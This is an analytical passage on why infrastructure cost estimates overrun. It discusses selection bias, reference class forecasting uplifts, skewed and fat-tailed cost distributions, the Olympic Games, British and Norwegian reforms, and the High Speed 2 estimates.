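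### What a forecaster would have to unlearn

The learning argument assumes that an honest forecaster whose projects keep overrunning has a bias that experience should correct. If the overruns come from selection, the forecaster has no such bias. The estimates are right on average across all the bridges, including the unbuilt ones, so another 30 years of practice could leave them unchanged. Flyvbjerg and Bester accepted in 2021 that a database of finished projects can show a bias even if the original estimates were "honest and balanced", and that some such effect is likely in any database of this kind.

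Selection alone, however, does not explain why overruns have not shrunk. Its effect depends on the size of the random errors in the estimates, and in the simulation, cutting their standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.3 halves the overrun. If selection caused most of the overruns over 70 years and they never shrank, then either the estimates became no more precise in that time or the competition between projects became fiercer. Failing to make estimates more precise is also a failure to learn, though it is not evidence that anyone lied.

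A finance ministry can correct for overruns even if its forecasters do not. If its projects overrun by 15 percent on average, it can add 15 percent to the total budget without knowing the reason or accusing any forecaster of a mistake. Selection therefore explains how overruns arise better than it explains why nobody allows for them. It could also explain why measured overruns persist if ministries do allow for them, but hold the money in a central reserve and leave the project estimates unchanged. Researchers who compared each project with its own estimate would still find the same 15 percent overrun.

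### How to correct for the choice

The simplest correction is an uplift, a percentage added to every estimate to offset the average past overrun. A uniform uplift does not change how projects rank, but it changes how many go ahead if the government builds every project that passes a threshold.

In *Naive calibration*, Antler and Bachi (2026) model a manager who corrects each new estimate by the average error in the company's records. They note that governments use this approach, known as reference class forecasting, to forecast construction projects from the recorded outcomes of similar finished ones. The records contain only the projects the company carried out, so the manager's own decisions affect the correction.

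In a simple example, a manager chooses among projects that each cost £40 million and bring in anything from nothing to £100 million, with every amount equally likely. Each revenue estimate has a 60 percent chance of being exactly right and is otherwise a random figure from the same range. At first the manager approves every project with an estimate of at least £40 million. The estimates for these projects average £70 million but the revenues average only £62 million, so the manager starts subtracting £8 million from every estimate. Now only projects with an original estimate of at least £48 million go ahead, and their original estimates exceed their revenues by an average of £9.6 million. The manager subtracts more, which raises the minimum again, and the process settles at a correction of £10 million and a minimum original estimate of £50 million.

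The estimates were not too high on average across all candidates. The manager has also begun to reject good projects, since a project estimated at £40 million brings in £44 million on average (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50). Someone who knew how reliable the estimates were would approve any project estimated at more than about £33 million.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave that name to the disappointment that follows from choosing the best-looking option. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses it should expect to fall short by that amount. Correcting for this works better when the correction takes account of how reliable each estimate is.

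The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option chosen is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than their original article stated. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, and at two standard deviations it is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

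Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction, which combines the estimate with what is already known about projects of that kind. If true costs and estimating errors both follow normal distributions, the correction is a weighted average:

corrected estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × average cost of such projects

*w* = *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance of true costs between projects and *E* is the variance of the estimating errors. The two bridges have the same true cost, so *V* and *w* are both zero. The corrected estimate is therefore always £100 million, and neither bridge overruns it.

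Unlike a uniform uplift, this correction can change which project looks cheapest. Suppose tunnels of a certain kind cost £100 million on average, with a standard deviation of £20 million:

| | Estimate (£m) | Standard deviation of the error (£m) | *w* | Corrected estimate (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel priced from a sketch | 80 | 40 | 0.2 | 96 |
| Tunnel priced after ground surveys | 90 | 10 | 0.8 | 92 |

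The tunnel with the lower estimate is probably the more expensive one, because its estimate says so little.

To use this method, an agency needs the average and spread of costs across all candidate projects, including those it didn't build. It can get the average from its old estimates if they were unbiased and it kept the ones for rejected projects. The reliability of the estimates is harder to judge, because the agency can measure errors only on finished projects. Agencies have trouble recording even what they spent, so probably few have done this.

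Learning only from finished projects can also make people too optimistic. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, studied investors who look up earlier projects that gave the same impression as the one they are considering, and invest if the average return exceeded the cost. They see only the projects that someone else liked enough to carry out, so they become overoptimistic and invest too much. A city that judges its tram plan by the trams other cities built could make the same mistake, because it never hears about the similar plans those cities examined and dropped. Antler and Bachi's manager consults the same kind of records but becomes too cautious.

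### Whether costs influence the choice

The selection effect would disappear if ministers always chose projects for reasons unrelated to the estimates, and would weaken if they sometimes did so. If the government in the first example picked the bridge with the lower estimate half the time and tossed a coin the rest of the time, the average accepted estimate would be about £96 million and the overspending would fall from 10 percent to 5.

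The evidence is mixed on whether costs and benefits influence which projects governments select. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite three studies that found an influence, and two that found little or no influence of the benefit-cost ratio. They argue that the predicted cost nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that planners discard many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate.

That is plausible, but early screening creates an overrun only if the error is still in the estimate that researchers later use as the baseline. Suppose planners pick a bridge because of a rough guess of £80 million, when such a bridge costs £100 million on average. If engineers then price it from scratch, their estimate will average £100 million, and the final cost will match it. Selection should therefore mainly cause estimates to rise after the choice. This fits Sweden, where most of the increase came between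 a project's entry into the national plan and the go-ahead. It fits the 2002 results less easily, because their baseline was the estimate at the decision to build. Selection can explain those overruns only if that estimate, or an earlier one with the same errors, affected the choice.

Traffic on new roads has been higher than forecast, which is as hard to explain by selection as by deception. A government that favours high ratios of benefits to costs will tend to choose projects with overestimated benefits, so traffic should be lower than forecast. If selection contributes to overruns on roads, it must do so mainly by favouring projects with underestimated costs.

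Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest testing their model on finished projects by checking whether the disappointment is smaller where the actual payoff is higher. That pattern would be evidence of selection, but it wouldn't rule out lying, because it would persist even if promoters exaggerated every payoff by the same amount. Projects that are not chosen on cost would make a better comparison. If the law requires a road agency to replace every unsafe bridge, a low estimate doesn't make a replacement more likely to be built. If those replacements overrun as much as similar bridges that had to compete for money, selection cannot be the main cause of the overruns.

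The two researchers write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. They make a strong case against inferring biased estimates from a one-sided record of overruns. Their model does not address the separate evidence from interviews in which planners admit to lowering their figures.

### The most likely cost and the average cost

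Honest estimates can also fall short even when no one is choosing between projects. When a client asks what a tunnel will cost, an estimator may naturally give the most likely figure. But the actual cost can exceed that figure by much more than it can fall below it. Good luck might cut the cost by a tenth, while very bad rock might multiply it several times.

Suppose a forecaster estimates that each of ten tunnels will cost £100 million. Seven cost £100 million, two cost £150 million and one costs £500 million. The forecaster correctly identified the most likely cost and was exactly right for seven of the ten tunnels. But the total is £1,500 million, or £150 million per tunnel, so the average overrun is 50 percent. Statisticians call costs like these skewed because the large errors are nearly all on one side.

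Forecasters can create the same gap by pricing each part of a project at its most likely cost. Imagine a station with ten parts, each of which independently has a 90 percent chance of costing £10 million and a 10 percent chance of costing £20 million. Adding up the most likely costs gives £100 million, but the average total is £110 million, and the station costs more than £100 million about 65 percent of the time. The most likely total is also £110 million, because the chance that exactly one part costs £20 million (39 percent) is higher than the chance that none does (35 percent).

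An agency that knows the average can correct its overall budget, but giving each project the average is wasteful. If every tunnel manager receives £150 million, seven of them have £50 million to spare, two have exactly enough and one is £350 million short. If the seven spend all they have, the total cost rises from £1,500 million to £1,850 million. A sensible agency might instead give each manager £100 million and keep £500 million in a central reserve. Its total budget would be right, but researchers who compared costs with the managers' budgets would find an average overrun of 50 percent in every decade.

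The 2002 data allow a rough check on whether this explains real overruns. A common curve for skewed costs is the lognormal distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of cost, then for this curve

average cost ÷ most likely cost = e^(1.5σ²)

If costs follow a lognormal curve and each estimate states the most likely cost, an average overrun of 28 percent implies σ ≈ 0.40, and about 66 percent of projects should overrun. In the 2002 sample of 258 projects, 86 percent did, which is far too many for chance to explain. So those estimates were probably not just honest statements of the most likely cost, unless real costs follow a very different curve.

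The early Swedish estimates fit the curve better. For an average increase of almost 60 percent, the curve implies that about 71 percent of the estimates should rise, and about 70 percent did in Eliasson's data. But it also implies a median increase of 37 percent, while half the Swedish increases were 20 percent or less, so Swedish costs seem to be even more skewed than the curve.

### Learning from rare disasters

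Skewed costs are hard to learn from because a forecaster may never meet the project that matters most. Someone who handles five tunnels like the ten above has a 59 percent chance of never seeing one that costs £500 million (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), if each tunnel has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. What the forecaster learns depends heavily on luck:

| £500 million tunnels among the five | Share of forecasters | Average overrun in their experience |
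|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 11% |
| One | 33% | 89% |
| Two or more | 8% | about 175% |

The true average overrun is 50 percent, but none of these groups sees an average close to that. Most forecasters conclude that adding 11 percent would be enough. A third have seen one disastrous overrun, and they may add too much or dismiss it as a freak event. Even if all of them studied their own records honestly and carefully, most would still add far too little.

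Pooling records helps, but slowly. An office would need records from about 540 such tunnels to know their average overrun to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. It would need 58 projects if overruns varied only as much as those in the 2002 sample.

Real overruns can be more extreme than this. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020), in *Regression to the Tail*, examined the 19 Olympic Games between 1960 and 2016 for which they could find both the bid estimate and the final cost. The average overrun was 172 percent. Without the Montreal Games, it would have been 142 percent.

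The researchers found that only fat-tailed distributions fit the data, meaning distributions in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. One candidate was a power law. In its simplest form, the chance that the final cost is more than *x* times the estimate is

(*m* ÷ *x*)^α

where *m* is the smallest ratio of cost to estimate, and a lower α means more extreme overruns. Their estimates of α ranged from 1.2 to 1.7. For any α between 1 and 2 the distribution has an average, but its variance is infinite, so the measured scatter tends to keep growing as data accumulate instead of settling down. The paper's abstract states that the average is infinite too, but that would require an α of 1 or less.

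With ordinary scatter, four times as much data halves the typical error in an average. Under a power law with α between 1 and 2, halving the error takes about 2^(α ÷ (α − 1)) times as much data, which is about five times if α is 1.7 but 64 times if α is 1.2. For a sample of 19 Games, 64 times as much data would be more than 1,200 Games.

For now, the estimate of the true average overrun for the Olympic Games depends on which curve one assumes. The lognormal curve implies 169 percent. The two power laws that Flyvbjerg and colleagues used imply 259 and 746 percent, and their statistical comparison could not establish which type of curve fits better. The chance of a Games costing at least ten times its estimate is about 0.3 percent on the fitted lognormal curve and 6 percent on the more extreme power law. None of the 19 Games in the data has done so, but even if the chance were 6 percent each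 time, the probability of seeing no such overrun in 19 Games would be more than a quarter.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that extreme values make it impossible to tell reliably whether Olympic overruns have changed over time. The 2021 dataset also contains extreme values, so it has the same weakness.

*The unpredictable financial costs of hosting the Olympic Games*, published by Play the Game, reports that the International Olympic Committee disputes the study's cost figures because they mix different budgets and include costs that did not belong to the Games. Different figures could change the average overrun and perhaps the fitted curve, but it would still take many Games to get a stable average if a few of them dominated the total.

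Rare disasters cannot explain the whole Olympic record, though. Of the 19 Games, 15 overran by more than 50 percent, and the median overrun was 118 percent. Even without knowing the exact average, a host could see that the usual estimate was much too low. Yet London's bid for 2012 included only 4.3 percent for unforeseen costs, and those Games overran by 76 percent. Beijing's bid for the 2022 Winter Games included 9.1 percent, which the committee described as in line with the risk at previous Games, but that would not have covered the overrun at any earlier Winter Games in the data.

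## Places where estimates have become more accurate

The best-documented improvements in cost estimates followed new rules. British planners must add a percentage to their estimates to cover the usual overrun, and Norway requires outside experts to check the estimates for large projects. Both rules can correct an estimate even if the original forecaster is as optimistic as before.

### How to read an uplift from past projects

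Reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's overrun from those on similar finished projects, takes four steps:

1. Choose a group of similar finished projects, called the reference class.
2. Calculate how much each one overran its estimate, and plot the overruns from smallest to largest.
3. Decide how great a risk of exceeding the new estimate is acceptable.
4. Read the matching overrun off the plot and add that percentage to the new estimate as an uplift.

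Britain's current uplifts come from Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020). This consultancy's database incorporates Flyvbjerg's and includes 202 British roads. It compared their final costs with the base cost, which is the estimate before any allowance for risk. The table applies the British figures for the outline business case, the middle of three planning stages, to a road with a base cost of £24.6 million:

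| Acceptable risk of exceeding the estimate | Uplift | Estimate with uplift (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 29.0 |
| 40% | 23% | 30.3 |
| 30% | 30% | 32.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 37.9 |

Cutting the risk of an overrun from 50 to 30 percent adds £3 million to the estimate. Cutting it from 30 to 20 percent adds another £5.9 million, because a minority of past roads had very large overruns.

*TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), the Department for Transport's official guidance for promoters, gives the example of an invented local road that would cost £23.6 million at 2024 prices. The planners raise this to £24.6 million because they expect construction prices to rise faster than other prices. They then add 23 percent, the average overrun at this stage, which gives £30.25 million. Finally, they add 4.3 percent because past forecasts of construction inflation were also too low. They use the resulting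 £31.55 million to judge whether the road is worth building.

The planners also price each risk they can identify, which gives only £29.1 million before the inflation adjustment. The example uses the higher figure because a list of known risks leaves out any that nobody has thought of. The Department for Transport's *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* web page now lists the May 2024 edition as the previous version, so a newer one may use different percentages.

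The recommended uplifts fall as the design develops:

| | Earliest business case | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Railways | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |

The figures for the early stages are less reliable than they look. In the international data, the uplift needed to cut the risk of a cost overrun to 20 percent is 17 percentage points higher at the outline stage than at the full business case, and 61 points higher at the earliest stage. These gaps are the same for roads, railways, buildings, and bridges and tunnels. Separate records for each type would be unlikely to produce identical gaps, so Oxford Global Projects presumably applied one adjustment to all of them.

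British officials use "optimism bias" more broadly than psychologists do. The guidance lists strategic behaviour by people who want a project approved as a possible cause of the bias, so the uplift is meant to correct for deception as well as honest optimism.

### Large British projects since 2003

The UK Treasury made reference class forecasting compulsory for large projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects approved after that and opened before 2019. Their costs overran by 5 percent on average, compared with 38 percent before the rule.

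However, the two groups of projects are very different. Government departments had discarded the older records, so Park took the 38 percent from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects. Of Park's 39 projects, 35 were roads, which tend to overrun less than other projects, whereas the review was not specific to transport. Park also measured overruns from the estimate at construction approval, after the design was complete, and most cost growth comes before then.

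Comparing roads with roads is fairer. When Flyvbjerg and Cowi drew up Britain's first transport uplifts in 2004, half of the roads in their reference class had overrun by more than about 15 percent. The median road in Park's sample cost 6 percent less than estimated. This is still a large improvement, although part of it may come from a later baseline or larger contingencies.

With only 39 projects, a single one can change the average a lot. One road overran by 176 percent, and without it the average overrun falls from 5 percent to less than 1 percent. The eight privately financed projects overran by 9 percent on average, compared with 1 percent for the 11 in the earlier review, but these groups are too small to show that anything changed.

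Better construction methods could have reduced overruns without any change in forecasting. To allow for this, Park also examined 68 large American projects from the same period, whose sponsors did not use reference class forecasting. These projects overran by 8 percent on average. The difference of about 2 percentage points from the British projects could easily be due to chance.

But British estimates were meant to have a 50 percent chance of being high enough, and American ones a 70 percent chance. Park therefore raised the British estimates to the American standard, which turned the average British overrun of 5 percent into an underrun of 5 percent. After this adjustment, the reported p-value for the difference between the countries is 0.03, which matches a one-sided test, where only a difference in one direction counts. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.06, and for roads alone the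 p-value is 0.09.

In Britain, 62 percent of projects stayed within budget. The American share was 53 percent, well below the 70 percent target. American sponsors had used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain cost and adds them up to show the range of possible totals. Such a simulation can give results that are too optimistic if the project team chooses ranges that are too narrow. This is evidence that formal risk assessment doesn't remove optimism bias by itself.

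The British comparison is encouraging, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the uplifts. It also provides little evidence that forecasts for individual projects became more accurate. Overruns on Park's British roads had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for roads in the 2002 sample.

Most other tests of the method are retrospective. Bayram and Al-Jibouri, for example, calculated uplifts from three quarters of a set of 420 finished buildings in Turkey and found that these made the estimates for the remaining quarter more accurate. This shows that past overruns help to predict others of the same kind. But the forecasters had written all the estimates before anyone proposed an uplift, so the test could not show how they would react to one.

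### Outside reviewers in Norway

An outside reviewer can examine each project's estimate instead of adding the same percentage to all of them. Eliasson cites a 2015 study by Odeck and colleagues, which found that external quality assurance of Norwegian estimates "radically reduced cost overruns". Eliasson also says that Welde and Klakegg reported similar results in 2022, after the system had been running longer.

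Like the observers in Buehler's experiments, a reviewer is probably less optimistic than the people who made the plan. A reviewer who does not work for the promoter also has less reason to keep the estimate low.

But other changes could have produced some of the improvement in Norway. The road administration also introduced more competition for construction work, and Eliasson cites another study by Odeck that found smaller overruns and delays afterwards. Competition can reduce overruns by lowering costs, even if the estimates are no better. A convincing evaluation would have to separate the effects of the two reforms, for example by comparing projects that had both with projects that had only one.

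The improvement also came after the large early increases in Norwegian road estimates, so the government may still have chosen its projects using figures that were far too low.

Park lists Denmark, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands among the countries that followed Britain in adopting uplifts, but found very little evidence anywhere about how well the method works on new projects.

One Australian result suggests that using past records in more detail can reduce both the average cost overrun and the variation between projects. Liu and Napier studied 11 Sydney Water projects whose estimates had based the risks of each component on the results of earlier projects. Oxford Global Projects reports that these projects cost 3.5 percent less than the contract budget on average, while 30 construction projects with conventional estimates cost 5.2 percent more. The standard deviation was 6 percentage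 points for the first group and 10 for the second. However, the two groups contained different kinds of work, and both were measured against the budget at contract award, when much of the uncertainty had gone.

### High Speed 2

Britain had required uplifts for 17 years when work on High Speed 2 began in 2020, but the estimate still proved far too low. These are the successive official figures for the line between London and Birmingham, in 2019 prices, from the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026):

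| | Cost (£bn, 2019 prices) |
|---|---|
| Official estimate, 2020 | 35 to 45 |
| Approved funding, 2020 | 44.6 |
| Official estimate, May 2026 | 70.9 to 82.2 |

The 2026 estimate is 59 to 84 percent above the approved funding. The more familiar range of £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion combines past spending, in the prices of the year it was spent, with future costs in 2025 prices.

It is useful to compare the increase with the uplifts for railways in the 2020 research, although the department only adopted them in 2021. Treating the bottom of the 2020 range, £35 billion, as the base cost gives these results:

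| Uplift on £35 billion | Percentage | Estimate (£bn, 2019 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Average at the full business case | 30% | 45.5 |
| Full business case, 20% risk of exceeding it | 60% | 56.0 |
| Average at the earliest business case | 56% | 54.6 |
| Earliest business case, 20% risk of exceeding it | 121% | 77.4 |

The average uplift for a mature project gives almost exactly the top of the 2020 range. Only the most cautious uplift for an earliest-stage project would have reached even the low end of the latest estimate. If the £35 billion already included some contingency, the base cost was lower, and every figure in the table would be lower too.

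A ministry chooses the uplift according to the stage a project has formally reached, but the design can be less complete than the stage implies. High Speed 2 may have needed the uplift for an immature project. Its new chief executive concluded in 2025 that construction had begun too soon. The transport secretary said in a written statement to the UK Parliament that HS2 Ltd, the company building the line, had not known accurately how much work it had done or how much was left.

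HS2 Ltd's current cost target is £93.2 billion, up from £44.6 billion. The company attributes 34 percent of the increase to inflation, 32 percent to underestimating the time and cost of the work, 23 percent to inefficient delivery and 11 percent to changes of scope. The scope changes were necessary work missing from the original plan, so they are also an estimating error. Excluding inflation, about two thirds of the increase came from work that planners had underpriced or left out (43 ÷ 66). The National Audit Office did not audit these figures, and the company's new managers have more reason to defend their own estimates than the old ones.

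Oxford Global Projects left out the lowest and highest 5 percent of overruns when it calculated the averages, so that a few extreme projects would not inflate every uplift. This is sensible for appraising an ordinary railway, but it made the averages less useful for a project that went this badly. When a few disasters account for much of the total overspending, a government that adds these averages to its estimates will still go over budget.

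One failure does not refute the method, because even with the 60 percent uplift, one railway in five in the reference class would have exceeded its estimate. But a success rate that counts every project equally is a poor guide to the total cost. Park's 107 British and American projects were worth about $91 billion together, roughly as much as High Speed 2 alone. The sample also left out unfinished projects, so it was likely to miss the slowest and most troubled ones.

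The low estimate probably affected the decision to build. The Department for Transport calculated that if it had known the current costs in 2020, the expected benefits would have been 0.3 to 0.4 times the cost, which it classes as poor value. It now puts the ratio for finishing the line at between 1.5 and 6.4, which is higher because it excludes money already spent and includes the costs of cancelling. An adequate uplift in 2020 could have changed the decision before the government spent money that an uplift in 2026 cannot recover.

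### Whether promoters cut their estimates to offset the uplift

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether reference class forecasting works against deception. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should also reduce deliberate bias if an independent agency checks the estimates, because the uplift added to an estimate depends on past results rather than the forecaster's motives. Park concluded that the British results support Kahneman.

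Better accuracy alone cannot show which kind of bias the uplift corrected. If estimates are too low by the same percentage, the same uplift corrects them whether the forecasters are honestly optimistic or lying. But the two should react differently to the rule, because a deceitful forecaster can reduce the base cost to offset the uplift, while an honest one has no reason to change it.

In an example from the Department for Transport's guidance, a road has a base cost of £95 million and benefits of £200 million, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.1. The 23 percent uplift raises the cost to £117 million and lowers the ratio to 1.7, which moves the road into a lower value-for-money category because the higher one starts at 2. To return the road to the higher category, its promoter would have to cut the base cost by 14 percent, to about £81 million (200 ÷ 2 ÷ 1.23).

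Promoters who only have to beat rival projects have less reason to cut their cost estimates to offset an uplift, because an equal uplift on every project leaves the ranking unchanged. A lack of such cuts would therefore be evidence of honesty only where promoters had to meet a fixed cost limit or reach a particular benefit-cost ratio.

Park reports the worry that planners will become more optimistic if they know that someone will adjust their figures, but offers no direct evidence. The results for British roads allow a rough test. Roads in the 2002 sample overran by 20.4 percent on average, and the first British uplift for a 50 percent risk was 15 percent. If forecasters had continued to make the same errors and planners had simply added the uplift, the average overrun would have been

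1.204 ÷ 1.15 − 1 ≈ 4.7%

Park's 35 British roads overran by 4.7 percent. If promoters had fully offset the uplift, the overrun would have stayed at about 20 percent.

The exact match is partly luck, since the margin of error on Park's average is about 13 points either way. So promoters seem unlikely to have offset the full uplift, but they could have offset half of it, because the average overrun would then have been about 12 percent, which is within the margin.

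The test also assumes that the estimates in Park's data included the uplift. Under the 2024 guidance, planners use uplifts to judge whether a project is worth building, and the guidance recommends using the separate risk assessment to set budget contingencies. If earlier planners did the same, Park's estimates may not have included the uplift, in which case something else made them more accurate.

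The records at Oxford Global Projects exclude contingencies and uplifts, so they provide a second, weaker check on whether promoters offset the uplift by lowering their base estimates. The consultancy's British road sample grew from 128 projects in 2004 to 202 in 2020. Suppose the original 128 overran by 20 percent on average and the other 74 all came after the rule. If promoters had fully offset a 15 percent uplift, the newer roads would have overrun their base estimates by about 38 percent, raising the average for all 202 to 27 percent. The actual average is 20 percent. However, some of the added roads may be older than the rule, and the consultancy leaves extreme overruns out of its average.

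Neither check shows the large cuts that would be expected if attempts to offset the uplift had been widespread. This is modest evidence against deception as the main cause of overruns on British roads, but it does not rule out deception as the main cause on railways competing for a grant. A better test would compare base costs with independent estimates of the same designs, before and after an uplift became compulsory.

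Published estimates can improve even if forecasters learn nothing. An engineer may keep underestimating road costs by the same amount while an official adds 15 percent to each estimate. Supporters of the learning argument can still ask why an honest profession did not adopt such a simple correction until 2003, but nobody could calculate the right percentage to add until someone had collected the final costs.

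### Choosing projects and controlling budgets

Eliasson thinks uplifts are worthwhile because they can remove the average overrun, but says they do not help governments choose the right projects. Adding the average Swedish cost increase of almost 60 percent to every early estimate would have roughly corrected the total, but the estimates would have been too high for at least three quarters of the projects and still too low for the few with enormous increases.

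British uplifts can change how different types of project rank on cost. At the outline stage, a railway estimated at £95 million looks cheaper than a road estimated at £100 million. The recommended uplifts raise the estimates to £126 million for the railway and £123 million for the road. The uplifts cannot show which of two similar railways has the less realistic estimate, but an outside reviewer who examines both designs might be able to tell.

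Park also reports the worry that uplifts raise the final cost because managers spend whatever is in the budget. The British results are mildly reassuring, since more than half of the projects finished within budget and the median project cost 5 percent less than estimated. But managers can finish under budget and still spend more than they would have with a smaller budget. To measure this effect, researchers would need similar projects that received different budgets for reasons unrelated to their likely cost.

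One safeguard is to give managers a lower target than the official estimate. In its *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026), the Department for Transport supports HS2 Ltd's target of £93.2 billion, set in the lower half of the official range to encourage efficiency, but accepts that the final cost may be higher. A final cost of £100 billion on the same price basis would be 7 percent over the target but within the official range.
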